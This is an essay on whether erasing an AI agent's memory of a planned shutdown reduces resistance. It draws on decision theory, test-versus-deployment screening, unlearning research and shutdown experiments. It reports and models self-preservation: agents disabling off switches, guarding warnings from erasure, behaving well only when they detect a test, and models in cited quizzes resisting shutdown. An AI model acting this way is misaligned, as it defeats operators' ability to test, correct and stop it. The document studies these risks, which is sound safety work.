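For permanent shutdowns, this confidence is more reasonable than it looks. Suppose 200 agents start, half of them in each of the two worlds above. After 20 episodes, all 100 agents in the safe world are still running, along with about 12 in the risky world. Each survivor believes it has about an 11 per cent chance of being in the risky world, which matches the share of survivors who are there. But if the operators restart the agents after each shutdown and delete their memories of it, all 200 eventually remember 20 quiet episodes,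 and half of them are in the risky world. The naive agent still puts the chance at 11 per cent, when it is really 50 per cent.

The effect is limited to risks that the agent has taken. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence about the cliff and can go on believing that the fall would kill it. Similarly, an agent that already avoids the places where shutdowns happen has no episodes there, so deleting interrupted episodes would not change what it believes about those places.

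The agent also wants to survive as much as before. Martin and colleagues show this most clearly for a version of the agent that knows its world exactly. Death counts as a reward of 0, so if all the other rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids certain death whenever it has a better option. If all the other rewards are negative, it chooses death. Its attitude to survival therefore depends on how the other rewards compare with 0. Surviving a risk only changes AIXI's estimate of the danger.

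### False memories

An operator could also fill the gaps in the agent's memory with invented episodes. In the example, the agent would remember 22 quiet episodes and the clock would match that number, so a naive agent would put the probability of the risky world at 9 per cent. An agent that knew about the substitution would go back to 50 per cent.

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect changes to its memory. One test is to work out what it would have done in each remembered situation and compare that with the recorded action. A mismatch means that somebody has tampered with the record.

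The test doesn't catch simple deletion. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that repeatedly lets the agent's record grow by a fixed number of steps, cuts off half of the new steps, and changes the last remaining observation. The agent would have taken every action left in the record, although more and more of its past is missing. A reliable clock would expose the deletion, but not a forged record of the right length. The paper argues, without a full proof, that an environment could forge the memory of some reward-seeking agents any number of times even if they had a clock, because such agents eventually settle into predictable behaviour that the environment can imitate. But an agent that acts to learn as much as possible about its world can be fooled only a limited number of times, since its actions are too hard to predict. An operator who can run a copy of the agent wouldn't need to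 predict anything, because the copy would produce the right actions.

An agent that knows its memory may be false has difficulty judging how likely each possible past is. To do so, it has to know what it would have done at the time, which depends on what it would have believed about its past then. Orseau and Ring propose a formula that avoids this circularity by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken. They also suggest that there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

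### Acting before the erasure

Erasure is too late if the agent can act as soon as it sees the warning, as in the example of the email read at nine and deleted at noon. An agent that knows about the noon deletion also has a reason to act before then.

Suppose an agent has a task worth 1. In the morning it reads that the operators will decide at three o'clock whether to shut it down that evening, and that the chances are even. It can disable the switch at any time for a penalty of 0.2. If it keeps its memory and hears the decision, it does best to wait:

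½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9.

Acting in the morning would give the agent only 0.8. It therefore disables the switch when the operators decide on a shutdown, which they do on half of such days.

Now the operators announce that they will wipe the agent's memory at noon and not tell it their decision. Assume that shutdowns are otherwise so rare that the agent will leave the switch alone once it has forgotten the warning. Its expected value is 0.5 if it does nothing in the morning and 0.8 if it disables the switch before noon, so it disables the switch on every such day, and the planned erasure doubles the amount of resistance.

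The operators could lock the switch until the afternoon. The agent then expects 0.9 if it still has its memory when the lock opens and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to save the warning. It might copy the warning to another file or interfere with the program that erases its memory. The operators then have to protect the erasure from the agent as well as the shutdown. They could hide the erasure too, but then they have another secret to keep, and the agent has a reason to protect any record that reveals the erasure.

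The operators could end this sequence by deleting the warning before the agent reads it, or by putting the erasing program where the agent can't reach it. But if they can build a barrier that strong, they could also put it around the shutdown switch. Erasure therefore helps mainly when the agent's memory is easier to protect from the agent than the switch is.

An agent may also have reasons to accept forgetting. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that makes whoever takes it forget selected facts, and show how it could solve a problem in selling information. A buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. If the buyer will certainly forget the secret unless the sale goes through, the seller can safely reveal it, and both buyer and seller may gain. For AI agents, Schlegel and Sun suggest running the buyer in a trusted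 execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that lets outsiders verify which program is running inside.

The buyer gains from forgetting because the seller can see that the buyer will forget. If nobody else responded to its forgetting, an agent would gain nothing from it, because it could keep its memory and act as though it had forgotten. Operators can create an advantage by giving certain work only to agents that forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may be willing to tell it their HIV status only if it deletes what it knows about anyone it rejects. A system that wants to find donors has reason to accept this condition. It would also agree to forget a warning of its own shutdown if it valued the work more than the warning.

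### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists say a decision problem has imperfect recall if the decision maker forgets something they once knew. The best-known example is from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

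He can't plan to drive past the first exit and take the second, because he can't tell them apart. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², for an expected value of

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

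This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He could carry out the plan by rolling a die at each intersection and exiting on a five or a six.

The driver makes this plan before he forgets anything, and he can still follow it afterwards because it doesn't depend on knowing where he is. An agent facing erasure can do the same. Suppose it knows that the operators will shut it down in one of its next ten sessions, which would make it lose a task worth 1. It also knows which session, but the operators will erase that detail before the sessions begin. Each time the agent disables the switch, it gives up 0.05, and the switch stays off for one session. With its memory intact, the agent would do this once and give up 0.05. Without it, the agent can disable the switch in every session and give up 0.5 in total, which is still less than the value of the task. It doesn't have to store this rule,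 because with the same goal and general knowledge it will work the rule out again each time. Erasure makes the agent give up ten times as much to resist, and resisting would no longer be worthwhile if it took more than 0.1 per session.

An agent with an unreliable memory can do much better if it sometimes acts at random. Orseau and Ring construct an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same state after each unrewarded step and rewards the agent only for doing something different from what it did before. A deterministic agent always does the same thing from the same memory, so it never earns the reward. If there are two actions, an agent that tosses a coin earns it half the time.

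Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in what the driver thinks once he reaches an intersection. He always reaches the first one, and he reaches the second with probability 2/3, so he should believe he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now chooses a new value of *p* for the rest of the drive, the best one is 1/3. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed.

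In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that there is no inconsistency, although planning a trip and acting at an intersection involve different considerations. The plan holds up if the driver considers changing only the choice in front of him and assumes that he will follow the plan at the other intersection. If he exits, he has a 40 per cent chance of being at the second intersection, so he can expect 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he can expect 2 if this is the first intersection and 1 if it is the second, which also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to deviate. Piccione and Rubinstein also show that the best plan is consistent if the driver reasons in this way. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* goes further and argues that one should describe decision problems so that a person never faces two indistinguishable choices on the same path.

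The dispute matters for AI because an agent that has forgotten its past might keep to its earlier plan or revise it, depending on how it reasons. The example assumes that the driver can't leave himself a reminder. If he could put a coin on the dashboard as he passed the first exit, he would get home every time and earn 4.

### Resetting an AI after every answer

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed the safety of an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Operators could reset the oracle after each answer, so that it starts every question with the same memory. Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed an especially restricted oracle that has a reset button and can answer only yes or no.

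Erasing a system's memory between questions prevents it from learning from its operators' reactions or building up notes on them. It also can't tell whether this is its first question or its thousandth. But the erasure doesn't change its goal. If it cares only about answering the current question well, it has nothing to gain from earlier or later runs. If it cares about something in the wider world, all its runs share that goal, and they could pursue it without shared memory by following a rule that each run can work out for itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström has objected that such a system might in principle pursue its own aims despite the resets, though he considers it unclear whether this would work in practice.

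### Tests that look like the real task

The strongest result in favour of erasure uses it to keep an agent from knowing whether it is being tested. Operators want to test an agent before they rely on it, but a capable agent with its own goals may behave well only when it recognises a test. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen's cars did something similar, using software that detected emissions tests. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider an agent that repeatedly faces the same task, sometimes in a test and once for real, and forgets each attempt before the next. The agent knows all the rules, including that it will forget.

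In the paper's model, an agent is either aligned, meaning it wants what its operator wants, or misaligned. It chooses between a good action and a bad one. The bad action could be disabling an off switch, though the paper doesn't discuss that case. Tests matter to the agent only because they determine whether the operator deploys it. In deployment, a misaligned agent gets *R* for the bad action and −1 for the good one. It gets 0 if the operator never deploys it.

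Suppose the operator runs *N* tests and deploys the agent only if it chooses the good action every time. An aligned agent always does. A misaligned agent can't behave well in the tests and badly afterwards, because every occasion looks the same. Always choosing the bad action means that it never gets deployed, and always choosing the good one means that it gets deployed and earns −1. So it chooses at random, like the driver. If it behaves well with probability *p*, it can expect

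*p*ᴺ × [*R*(1 − *p*) − *p*],

which is highest when

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

With *R* = 4, this gives:

| Tests | Chance of the good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 73% | 4% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% |

More tests make the agent behave better in each one, but *p* never exceeds *R*/(*R* + 1), or 80 per cent here, because above that level deployment would have negative value for the agent. An agent that misbehaves at least one time in five will almost certainly misbehave at least once in a long series of tests. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. There is also a disciplining effect. A misaligned agent that passes the tests still chooses the good action in deployment with probability *p*, because it can't tell that the tests are over.

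Sometimes the operator would rather discipline misaligned agents than exclude them. If a good action helps the operator as much as a bad one harms it, an agent that behaves well 80 per cent of the time is worth deploying. The operator can then announce a pass mark slightly under 80 per cent. With enough tests, a misaligned agent's best strategy is to behave just well enough to pass, both in the tests and afterwards.

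This requires the operator to keep to the pass mark. If the agent's usual behaviour makes it worth deploying, the operator will be tempted to deploy it even when it fails, and then the agent has no reason to behave well. Screening doesn't have this weakness. Chen and colleagues show that an operator who makes no binding promise can still use the tests to exclude misaligned agents, but can't do better than that.

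An operator could also create uncertainty without erasing anything, by choosing the number of tests at random. If the real task is equally likely to be any one of a hundred episodes, a misaligned agent acts badly in the first, which is real only one time in a hundred. But the operator must be willing to deploy the agent whenever the random draw requires it. At the last possible episode, a misaligned agent knows that the task is real and acts badly, so a cautious operator would refuse to deploy it. Chen and colleagues prove that without a binding promise to deploy, these tests are no better than relying on the operator's initial suspicion. Erasure makes the tests useful to operators who can't make that promise.

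The method doesn't change what a misaligned agent wants, but it can hide it well, as a variation using payoffs from Tewolde and colleagues shows. Their agent gets 10 for the bad action in deployment, 1 for the good one, and 0 if the tests catch it, so unlike the previous agent it would rather be deployed and behave well than not be deployed. If it behaves well with probability *p* each time, its expected payoff with two certain tests is 10*p*² − 9*p*³, and it does best to behave well 74 per cent of the time. With nine tests, it does best to behave well every time, which makes it indistinguishable from an aligned agent in both the tests and deployment. But if it ever learns that it has been deployed, it will switch to the bad action at once, because it gains 9 by doing so.

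An agent can act on a clue that it is in deployment without being certain. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works with enough tests if any clue the agent might see in deployment also keeps appearing in tests. For example, if a clue appears in most real tasks but only one test in a hundred, a thousand tests will give about ten chances to catch an agent that misbehaves whenever it sees the clue. A clue that appears only in deployment breaks the guarantee, because the agent can behave perfectly until it sees the clue.

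The theory describes agents that find the best strategy, which real agents may not manage. Tewolde and colleagues note that finding it is computationally hard in general, and a commercial program failed to find it within hours on their larger test problems. They also extend the model to several kinds of task and several rounds of deployment. In the extended model, an agent may behave well when writing essays, for example, because it hopes for a chance to misbehave when writing code.

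Operators must also be able to recognise a bad action during a test and simulate the task convincingly. Chen and colleagues point out that both may be hardest for long, economically valuable tasks, and that repeatedly running an agent with altered memories could be unethical if AI systems have welfare. The agent must start each attempt with exactly the same memory, since it could otherwise use something as small as a leftover file counting earlier attempts to work out when the tests have ended.

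## Can the memory of a present-day AI agent be erased, and what is lost?

The theory of forgetful agents assumes that operators can find and remove every trace of the past, but a language-model agent of 2026 leaves such traces in many places. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry stored information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving that information and 66 with forgetting it. Only 27 offer any way to return the agent to an earlier state or undo what it did.

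### Where a shutdown notice ends up

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and works in sessions of a hundred steps. At step 40 it opens an email announcing that the company will shut it down on Friday at five and replace it. The email is now in the agent's context, the text that its language model reads before each step.

When the context gets too long, the agent replaces its older turns with a summary. It may write notes for later sessions, which the surrounding software puts back into the context when a session starts. It can also leave files and unfinished plans on the company's computers. Finally, the computer running the model keeps a cache of the intermediate numbers it has computed for each token, to avoid processing the same text again at every step. Those numbers depend on all the text before the token, so the ones cached for text after the email depend partly on the email.

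The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, so reading the email doesn't change them. But developers may later train a model on the record of the session, and Ding and colleagues describe experimental agents that adjust some of their own weights during a run.

| Where | What remains of the notice | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The email, word for word | Cutting the email and whatever the agent wrote because of it |
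| Summary | A paraphrase: "finish open invoices before the handover" | Writing the summary again from text without the email |
| Long-term notes | "Deadline for all work: Friday 17:00" | Deleting the note and every other note based on it |
| Files and plans | A plan to export its templates on Thursday; the original on the mail server | Finding each file and blocking the way back to the email |
| Cache | Numbers computed from the email | Discarding the cache from the email onwards and computing it again |
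| Weights | Nothing, unless someone trains on the session | Retraining without the session, or unlearning |

Most memory systems do far less than this. Ding and colleagues describe the usual kind of deletion as "a retrieval edit", because it changes what the agent finds when it searches its memory but leaves the derived copies alone. Some systems make old records come up less often, but the right question still retrieves them. Others delete a note at the user's request but keep the summary the agent wrote from it.

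Computer security has long had the same problem. After someone deletes a file, the operating system reports that it no longer exists, but its contents may still be on the drive. Shands and Talcott argue in *Intentional Forgetting* (2021) that a system can forget something thoroughly only if it prepares in advance by marking the data and tracking every copy. One established shortcut is to encrypt a large block of data and later destroy the key. This wouldn't be enough for the invoice agent, because once the model has read the email, it can restate the news in new text outside the encrypted block.

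### The twin that never saw the email

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose a strict standard for forgetting in *Forgetting Without Restarting*. After erasure, the agent should behave exactly like a copy that went through the same session but never saw the information.

They describe the session as a sequence of states,

R*ₜ* = F(R*ₜ*₋₁, o*ₜ*),

where R*ₜ* is the agent's working state after step *t*, o*ₜ* is what it observes at that step, and F stands for the model and the software around it. The information enters at step τ. The twin receives the same observations with that information removed. Forgetting is exact if the agent's state at the final step, T, becomes identical to the twin's. If the model chooses its words partly at random, its future behaviour has to follow the same probabilities as the twin's, or very nearly.

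Before step τ, the agent and its twin have seen the same things, so their states are the same and the operator can keep that part of the session. From step τ onwards, the model has read the whole state each time, including the information. Without a way to trace which parts it used, nobody can certify that a later summary or plan is free of it. The operator therefore has to go back to the state before step τ and run the rest again, which takes

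T − τ + 1

steps. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no exact method needs fewer. For the invoice agent, that means rerunning 100 − 40 + 1 = 61 steps. If the email had arrived at step 95, it would mean rerunning six.

To compare this with simpler kinds of deletion, they built 280 test episodes from three existing collections. LongMemEval supplied facts about a user, ToolSandbox supplied identifiers from the results of the agent's commands, and AgentDojo supplied office, banking and travel tasks. In each episode, the agent learned a fact and used it, for instance in a summary or a plan. The researchers then applied one method of forgetting and gave the agent a new task, such as making an appointment near the user's home. They counted a leak if the fact appeared in the answer, in a command or in the agent's notes.

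| What the operator does | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Deletes the stored record | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tells the agent to forget | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Removes the source, keeps summaries and plans | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Removes the source and everything derived from it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reruns the session from the point of entry | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

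Deleting the stored record, which is what current products offer, made no difference. Telling the agent to forget looks much better, but only because the AgentDojo task never called for the fact. When Yao and colleagues tried six kinds of question on each agent, at least one kind revealed the fact every time, in all three collections. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget revealed the fact in at least 87 per cent of cases.

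Removing everything derived from the fact stopped the leaks, but the agent also lost plans its twin would have had and no longer chose the same commands as the twin. Removing only the fact's own entries from the cache was worse, because the agent still leaked the fact in up to 93 per cent of episodes and its actions differed more from the twin's than if nothing had been removed.

Another of their experiments matters more for shutdown, because an operator worries about what an agent does after reading a shutdown notice, whether or not the agent mentions the notice. A user had told the agent to avoid a brand and later withdrew the instruction. The agent then chose between that brand and a nearly equivalent provider. Twins that had never seen the instruction picked the other provider 32 per cent of the time. Agents whose stored record the researchers had deleted picked it every time and never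 gave the reason. When the researchers removed the source but kept the summaries, agents still picked it 80 per cent of the time. An operator who searched these agents' output for the forbidden information would have found nothing and passed them all.

Yao and colleagues' own method, selective replay, brought the figure back to 32 per cent. While the agent works, the software records which source each summary, plan or command came from. When a request to forget arrives, the software finds where the information entered, restores the agent's state from just before that point and reruns the remaining steps without it. Commands with real consequences run only in simulation during the replay, so the invoice agent wouldn't pay anyone twice. On average the method recomputed 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. Part of that saving depends on knowing which later turns had nothing to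 do with the fact, and this may be hard to establish in a real session.

The method has limits that matter for a shutdown notice. It can't undo what the agent has already done in the outside world, and it doesn't remove other information that would let the agent infer what was erased. It also replays other people's messages unchanged. Suppose the agent responded to the email by asking the accountant to send all her receipts before Friday, and she answered, "Done. Sorry to see you go." The replay would put her answer back into the agent's context, although the twin would never have received it. The experiments used small models, with seven or eight billion weights, in short sessions, and none involved a shutdown.

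### Asking agents to forget

Selective replay is a research method, but *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems that developers can use today. Its benchmark consists of 50 long invented conversations between a user and an assistant, in which the user makes a total of 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the control version, so a system that never stored the fact gets no credit.

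After each conversation, the researchers checked whether the system still revealed the deleted fact, remembered three unrelated facts, and could learn a new fact of the same kind as the deleted one. They also tried five ways of extracting the deleted fact, such as role play and yes-or-no guessing. They tested six memory systems with up to three language models, and models that had no separate memory and reread the whole conversation. The table shows some of the percentages.

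| System and model | Recalls facts in the control version | Forgets on request | Keeps unrelated facts | Resists extraction | Requests passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6-Luna | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 0 |
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 1.5 |
| Whole conversation, GPT-5.6-Luna | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 | 0 |
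| Whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 | 0.7 |

The best result in the last column, 1.5 per cent, is two requests out of 135. The measure is very demanding because a system passes a request only if it answers every connected question correctly. A request about a single fact has around eleven questions, so a system that got each one right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 9 per cent of such requests. But the separate scores are poor too. No system forgot much more than half of what the user asked it to forget, and the one that forgot the most did so partly by refusing to answer. In 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it said that it didn't have the information.

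Some systems have no way to delete anything. The simplest one stores the request to forget as one more piece of conversation. Telling such an agent to forget that it will be shut down on Friday would add a second record of the shutdown to its memory. Requests to forget a whole category, such as everything medical, were among the hardest to carry out, and a request to forget everything about being shut down would be of that kind.

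The benchmark relies on the agent's own memory system to forget information. That may be reasonable for a user's home address, which the agent has no reason to keep, but it is a poor arrangement for a shutdown notice, which the agent would benefit from remembering.

### An erasure that worked

Researchers at MIT erased memories from outside the agent and had more success. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), thirteen copies of a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours controlling a body on a simulated island, with no task. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared each agent's context. Only the agent's files survived, including one for general knowledge and one for past events.

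The researchers then gave the agents goals, including building as many five-block towers as possible within an hour. The island has twelve blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more blocks. One agent had written this down. When the researchers erased every mention of the technique from its two memory files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same.

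Other erasures had more complicated effects. One agent had discovered that a block flies much higher if you throw it in mid-jump. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But it got more objects up there when that was the goal, apparently because it went back to a slower and more reliable method. Another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers had erased this belief. These comparisons come from three selected agents, with five runs for each version and goal.

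Erasure was easier here than in Yao and colleagues' experiments. Each test began with a fresh context, with no summaries or cached numbers from the session in which the agent learned the technique. The island was also new to the model, so its weights contained nothing about rocks that produce blocks. But the agent could rediscover the technique. Two of thirteen agents with no experience of the island built more than two towers in their first hour.

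The notice about Friday is similar to the rock technique. It concerns only this agent, appears in a limited number of places and isn't in the weights. An operator has a good chance of removing it by ending the session, cleaning all the files the agent can reach and starting a new one. Removing it while the session continues is much harder and requires something like selective replay.

### Why general knowledge of shutdown is harder to remove

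Even after a perfect erasure, the invoice agent, like its twin, still has the knowledge from training that companies shut programs down. Removing that knowledge would require machine unlearning.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main unlearning methods. The simplest reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. This tends to damage unrelated abilities, so developers usually train the model at the same time to keep its other answers unchanged. Another method pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever the unwanted topic comes up. According to one study cited in the review, much of this effect comes from noise that the model adds after detecting the topic, and a model that works this way still has to recognise the topic. Developers can also train a model to answer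 "I don't know", which suppresses the answer more directly than it removes the knowledge.

Barez and colleagues conclude that adjusting a trained model to remove a capability typically masks it and leaves most of what produces it in place. Further training on a small amount of data can restore the knowledge, even if the data are harmless and unrelated to it. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) also describes existing unlearning techniques as easily reversible, and reports a method that resists reversal significantly better.

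Compressing a model to reduce its running costs can have the same effect. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when an operator compresses the model to four bits per weight. Rounding is a plausible reason. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so if unlearning moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and both round to 0.4, the compression cancels the change. This paper, too, proposes a method and reports that it holds up better. Its tests used multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer hazards, and it cautions that the results may not carry over to other subjects.

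Knowledge of shutdown is probably harder to erase than knowledge of these subjects. A dangerous recipe consists of particular facts, but a model can infer that it might be shut down from facts that almost any useful agent needs: it is a program, programs run on computers, people turn computers off, and companies cancel services they no longer want. An agent that pays invoices, for example, needs the concept of a cancelled service. Barez and colleagues raise the same difficulty about hacking, where a model that has lost its knowledge of an attack may reconstruct it from basic programming knowledge.

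Removing the knowledge could also make the agent less safe. Barez and colleagues warn, for example, that a model that no longer knows about security flaws may fail to avoid them. An agent that doesn't understand what a stop command is may not obey one, and it may switch off another machine without realising what it has done.

A narrower target might be more practical. Barez and colleagues suggest unlearning a system's knowledge of its own situation, such as who developed it and how they train and deploy it. This would leave the concept of shutdown intact but remove some of the facts that connect it to the agent. But many of those facts are public, and DeChant (2025) points out in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that public information is hard to keep from an agent with internet access, even if developers have removed it from the weights. An agent's own history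 is not public, and DeChant considers it the easiest kind of information to withhold.

### Who should control an agent's memory

DeChant argues that people should have complete control over what an agent remembers. They should be able to understand its memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. The agent should not be able to edit them. If its reward depends on what its memory shows it has done, it might find it easier to change the memory than to do the work.

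Part of the argument is that memory helps an agent deceive people, because to keep up a false story over weeks it has to remember both what it did and what it told them. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation, used strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about long-term memory, since a scratchpad also helps a model think and GPT-4 is an old model. The argument about safety audits applies more directly to shutdown. An agent that remembers when it was audited may learn to predict the next audit, and could learn the pattern of its shutdowns the same way.

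Current agents are far from meeting these principles. Like many agents, the ones on the island wrote and revised their own notes, which is how they improved. If an agent couldn't change its notes after writing them, a person would have to correct any false ones.

### What disappears with the memory

DeChant also values memory as a safeguard. People can't watch everything an agent does, so they will often have to ask it what it did. They need an accurate account of its actions before they can explain why it took them.

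Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier twice and the operator stops it, erases the session and restarts it. If someone asks about the missing money the next day, the agent won't know what happened, and it may make the same mistake again. If it had written itself a rule after the operator stopped it, such as "check for an earlier payment first", the twin standard would require erasing that rule too, however useful it was, because a twin that was never stopped wouldn't have written it.

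The operator can put the lesson back by hand. DeChant suggests giving agents memories of things they never experienced, including examples of what not to do. A note to check every payment for duplicates would improve the agent's work without revealing that anyone had stopped it. Someone must first find out what went wrong, which is easier with a complete record.

Developers also need the record to learn what the agent was trying to do. If the agent read the notice about Friday and then searched the company's files for the administrator's password, that search would be some of the best evidence they could get. If they erased every copy of the record, the agent would look harmless and they wouldn't know about the problem.

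The obvious solution is to erase the agent's copy and keep another one outside its reach. Banks do something similar when a transfer fails halfway. The customer's account looks as though nothing had happened, but as Shands and Talcott note, the bank's logs keep every intermediate step for later audits. Selective replay depends on such a log, since the software can't reconstruct the twin's session unless the operator keeps a detailed record of the real one, including what the agent forgets.

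The operator has to keep an outside log away from the agent, which may have access to much of the company's network, and out of the data used to train the next model. The log may also conflict with privacy. A user who asks an agent to forget a home address wants the address deleted from the logs too, but the operator has good reason to keep a shutdown notice there.

A log can't record a warning sign that the erasure prevented. If the operator removes the email before the agent reads it, the agent never searches for the password, and the developers never learn that it would have. They could find out by showing the email to one copy of the agent in a sealed test environment and comparing its behaviour with that of a copy that hasn't seen the email. Barez and colleagues propose using unlearning in a similar way, to diagnose how a system's behaviour depends on what it knows about itself.

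### Honesty and welfare

Some ways of hiding a planned shutdown from an agent are more honest than others. Deleting an email about the shutdown withholds information, while telling the agent that nobody plans to shut it down, or filling the gap in its memory with invented episodes, deceives it.

Deceiving an agent has a practical disadvantage, even for people who think we owe AI systems nothing. Operators sometimes need an agent to believe them, for example when they promise to restart it after an investigation. An agent that knows they falsify its memories has less reason to trust that promise and accept the shutdown. Operators could instead tell the agent that they sometimes remove records of planned shutdowns, without saying when. Employees accept that managers don't tell them everything, and an agent that knows about this policy isn't deceived about it. But it can then take into account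 that a shutdown notice may have been removed.

If AI systems have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, erasing their memories might also harm them. It is an open question whether any present system has welfare, and behaviour doesn't settle it. One of the agents on the island had scattered some blocks by accident, and the hourly reset was going to remove them. The agent decided to take a last walk among them, writing that "it'll all reset next session, so I want to feel it now". Cloos and colleagues describe this as play-like behaviour and leave open whether the agent experiences anything.

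Memory loss is bad for people partly because it cuts them off from work and relationships they care about. An agent that has kept notes on a project for months could lose something comparable, if it is capable of caring. Most agents already lose their context at the end of every session, so deleting one email may add very little to the loss, but the routine losses may not be harmless either. Forgetting about a coming shutdown might spare an agent distress, but it would also take away the chance to object or to finish something first.

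Archiving the erased memories would address some of these concerns at little expense. The archive would preserve evidence of what the agent did, and operators could restore the memories if people later conclude that the loss mattered. After a permanent shutdown, restoring the agent's memories would be possible only if the operators had also kept the model's weights.

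## What do shutdown tests on language models show?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether erasing every copy of a shutdown notice from an agent's notes, files and context makes it less likely to resist. Such an experiment could show the notice to a group of agents, erase it for half of them, and give them all a chance to interfere with the shutdown. The two closest studies did not combine an announced shutdown with an erasure. In Yao and colleagues' test, a deleted instruction kept influencing the agents' choice of provider. In Gallego's gridworld, Claude pressed the button that disables the interruption without remembering any earlier episode.

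Existing shutdown tests vary factors other than memory erasure, such as how clear the instructions are, whether the model has finished its work, and what data it trained on. They are indirect evidence about erasure because they help explain why a model resists. Erasure can only work if it removes something the resistance depends on.

### A maths quiz that ends in a shutdown

The best-known test is the maths quiz described earlier, in which the model learns partway through that asking for the next problem will shut it down. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave the quiz to thirteen models. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions after learning about the shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of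 runs.

Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they specified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the current task, Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when they stated that this instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

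Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He adds that this is one study of one task in which resistance harmed nobody, and that most of the resistance that remained after the added instructions came from one model out of thirteen. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the quiz, but they are less reassuring to an operator, who has to choose the wording of the instructions before knowing how a particular model will respond.

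### Unclear instructions or self-preservation?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why models resist shutdown in this quiz. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their behaviour, rebuilt the test and ran it mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version, the model must submit its answers at the end to complete the task. The shutdown notice arrives with the third problem, so a model that complies can't submit its answers.

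The team used a stricter measure than Palisade. A model complied only if its next action was to ask for another problem, which triggered the shutdown. Any other action counted as non-compliance, including looking around the file system or trying to hand in the answers early. Each row of the table covers 1,000 episodes.

| Version of the test | Gemini complies at once |
|---|---|
| The notice comes without warning | 7% |
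| The instructions warn that a notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The instructions say that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Two other models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, across 500 episodes each. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the real failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

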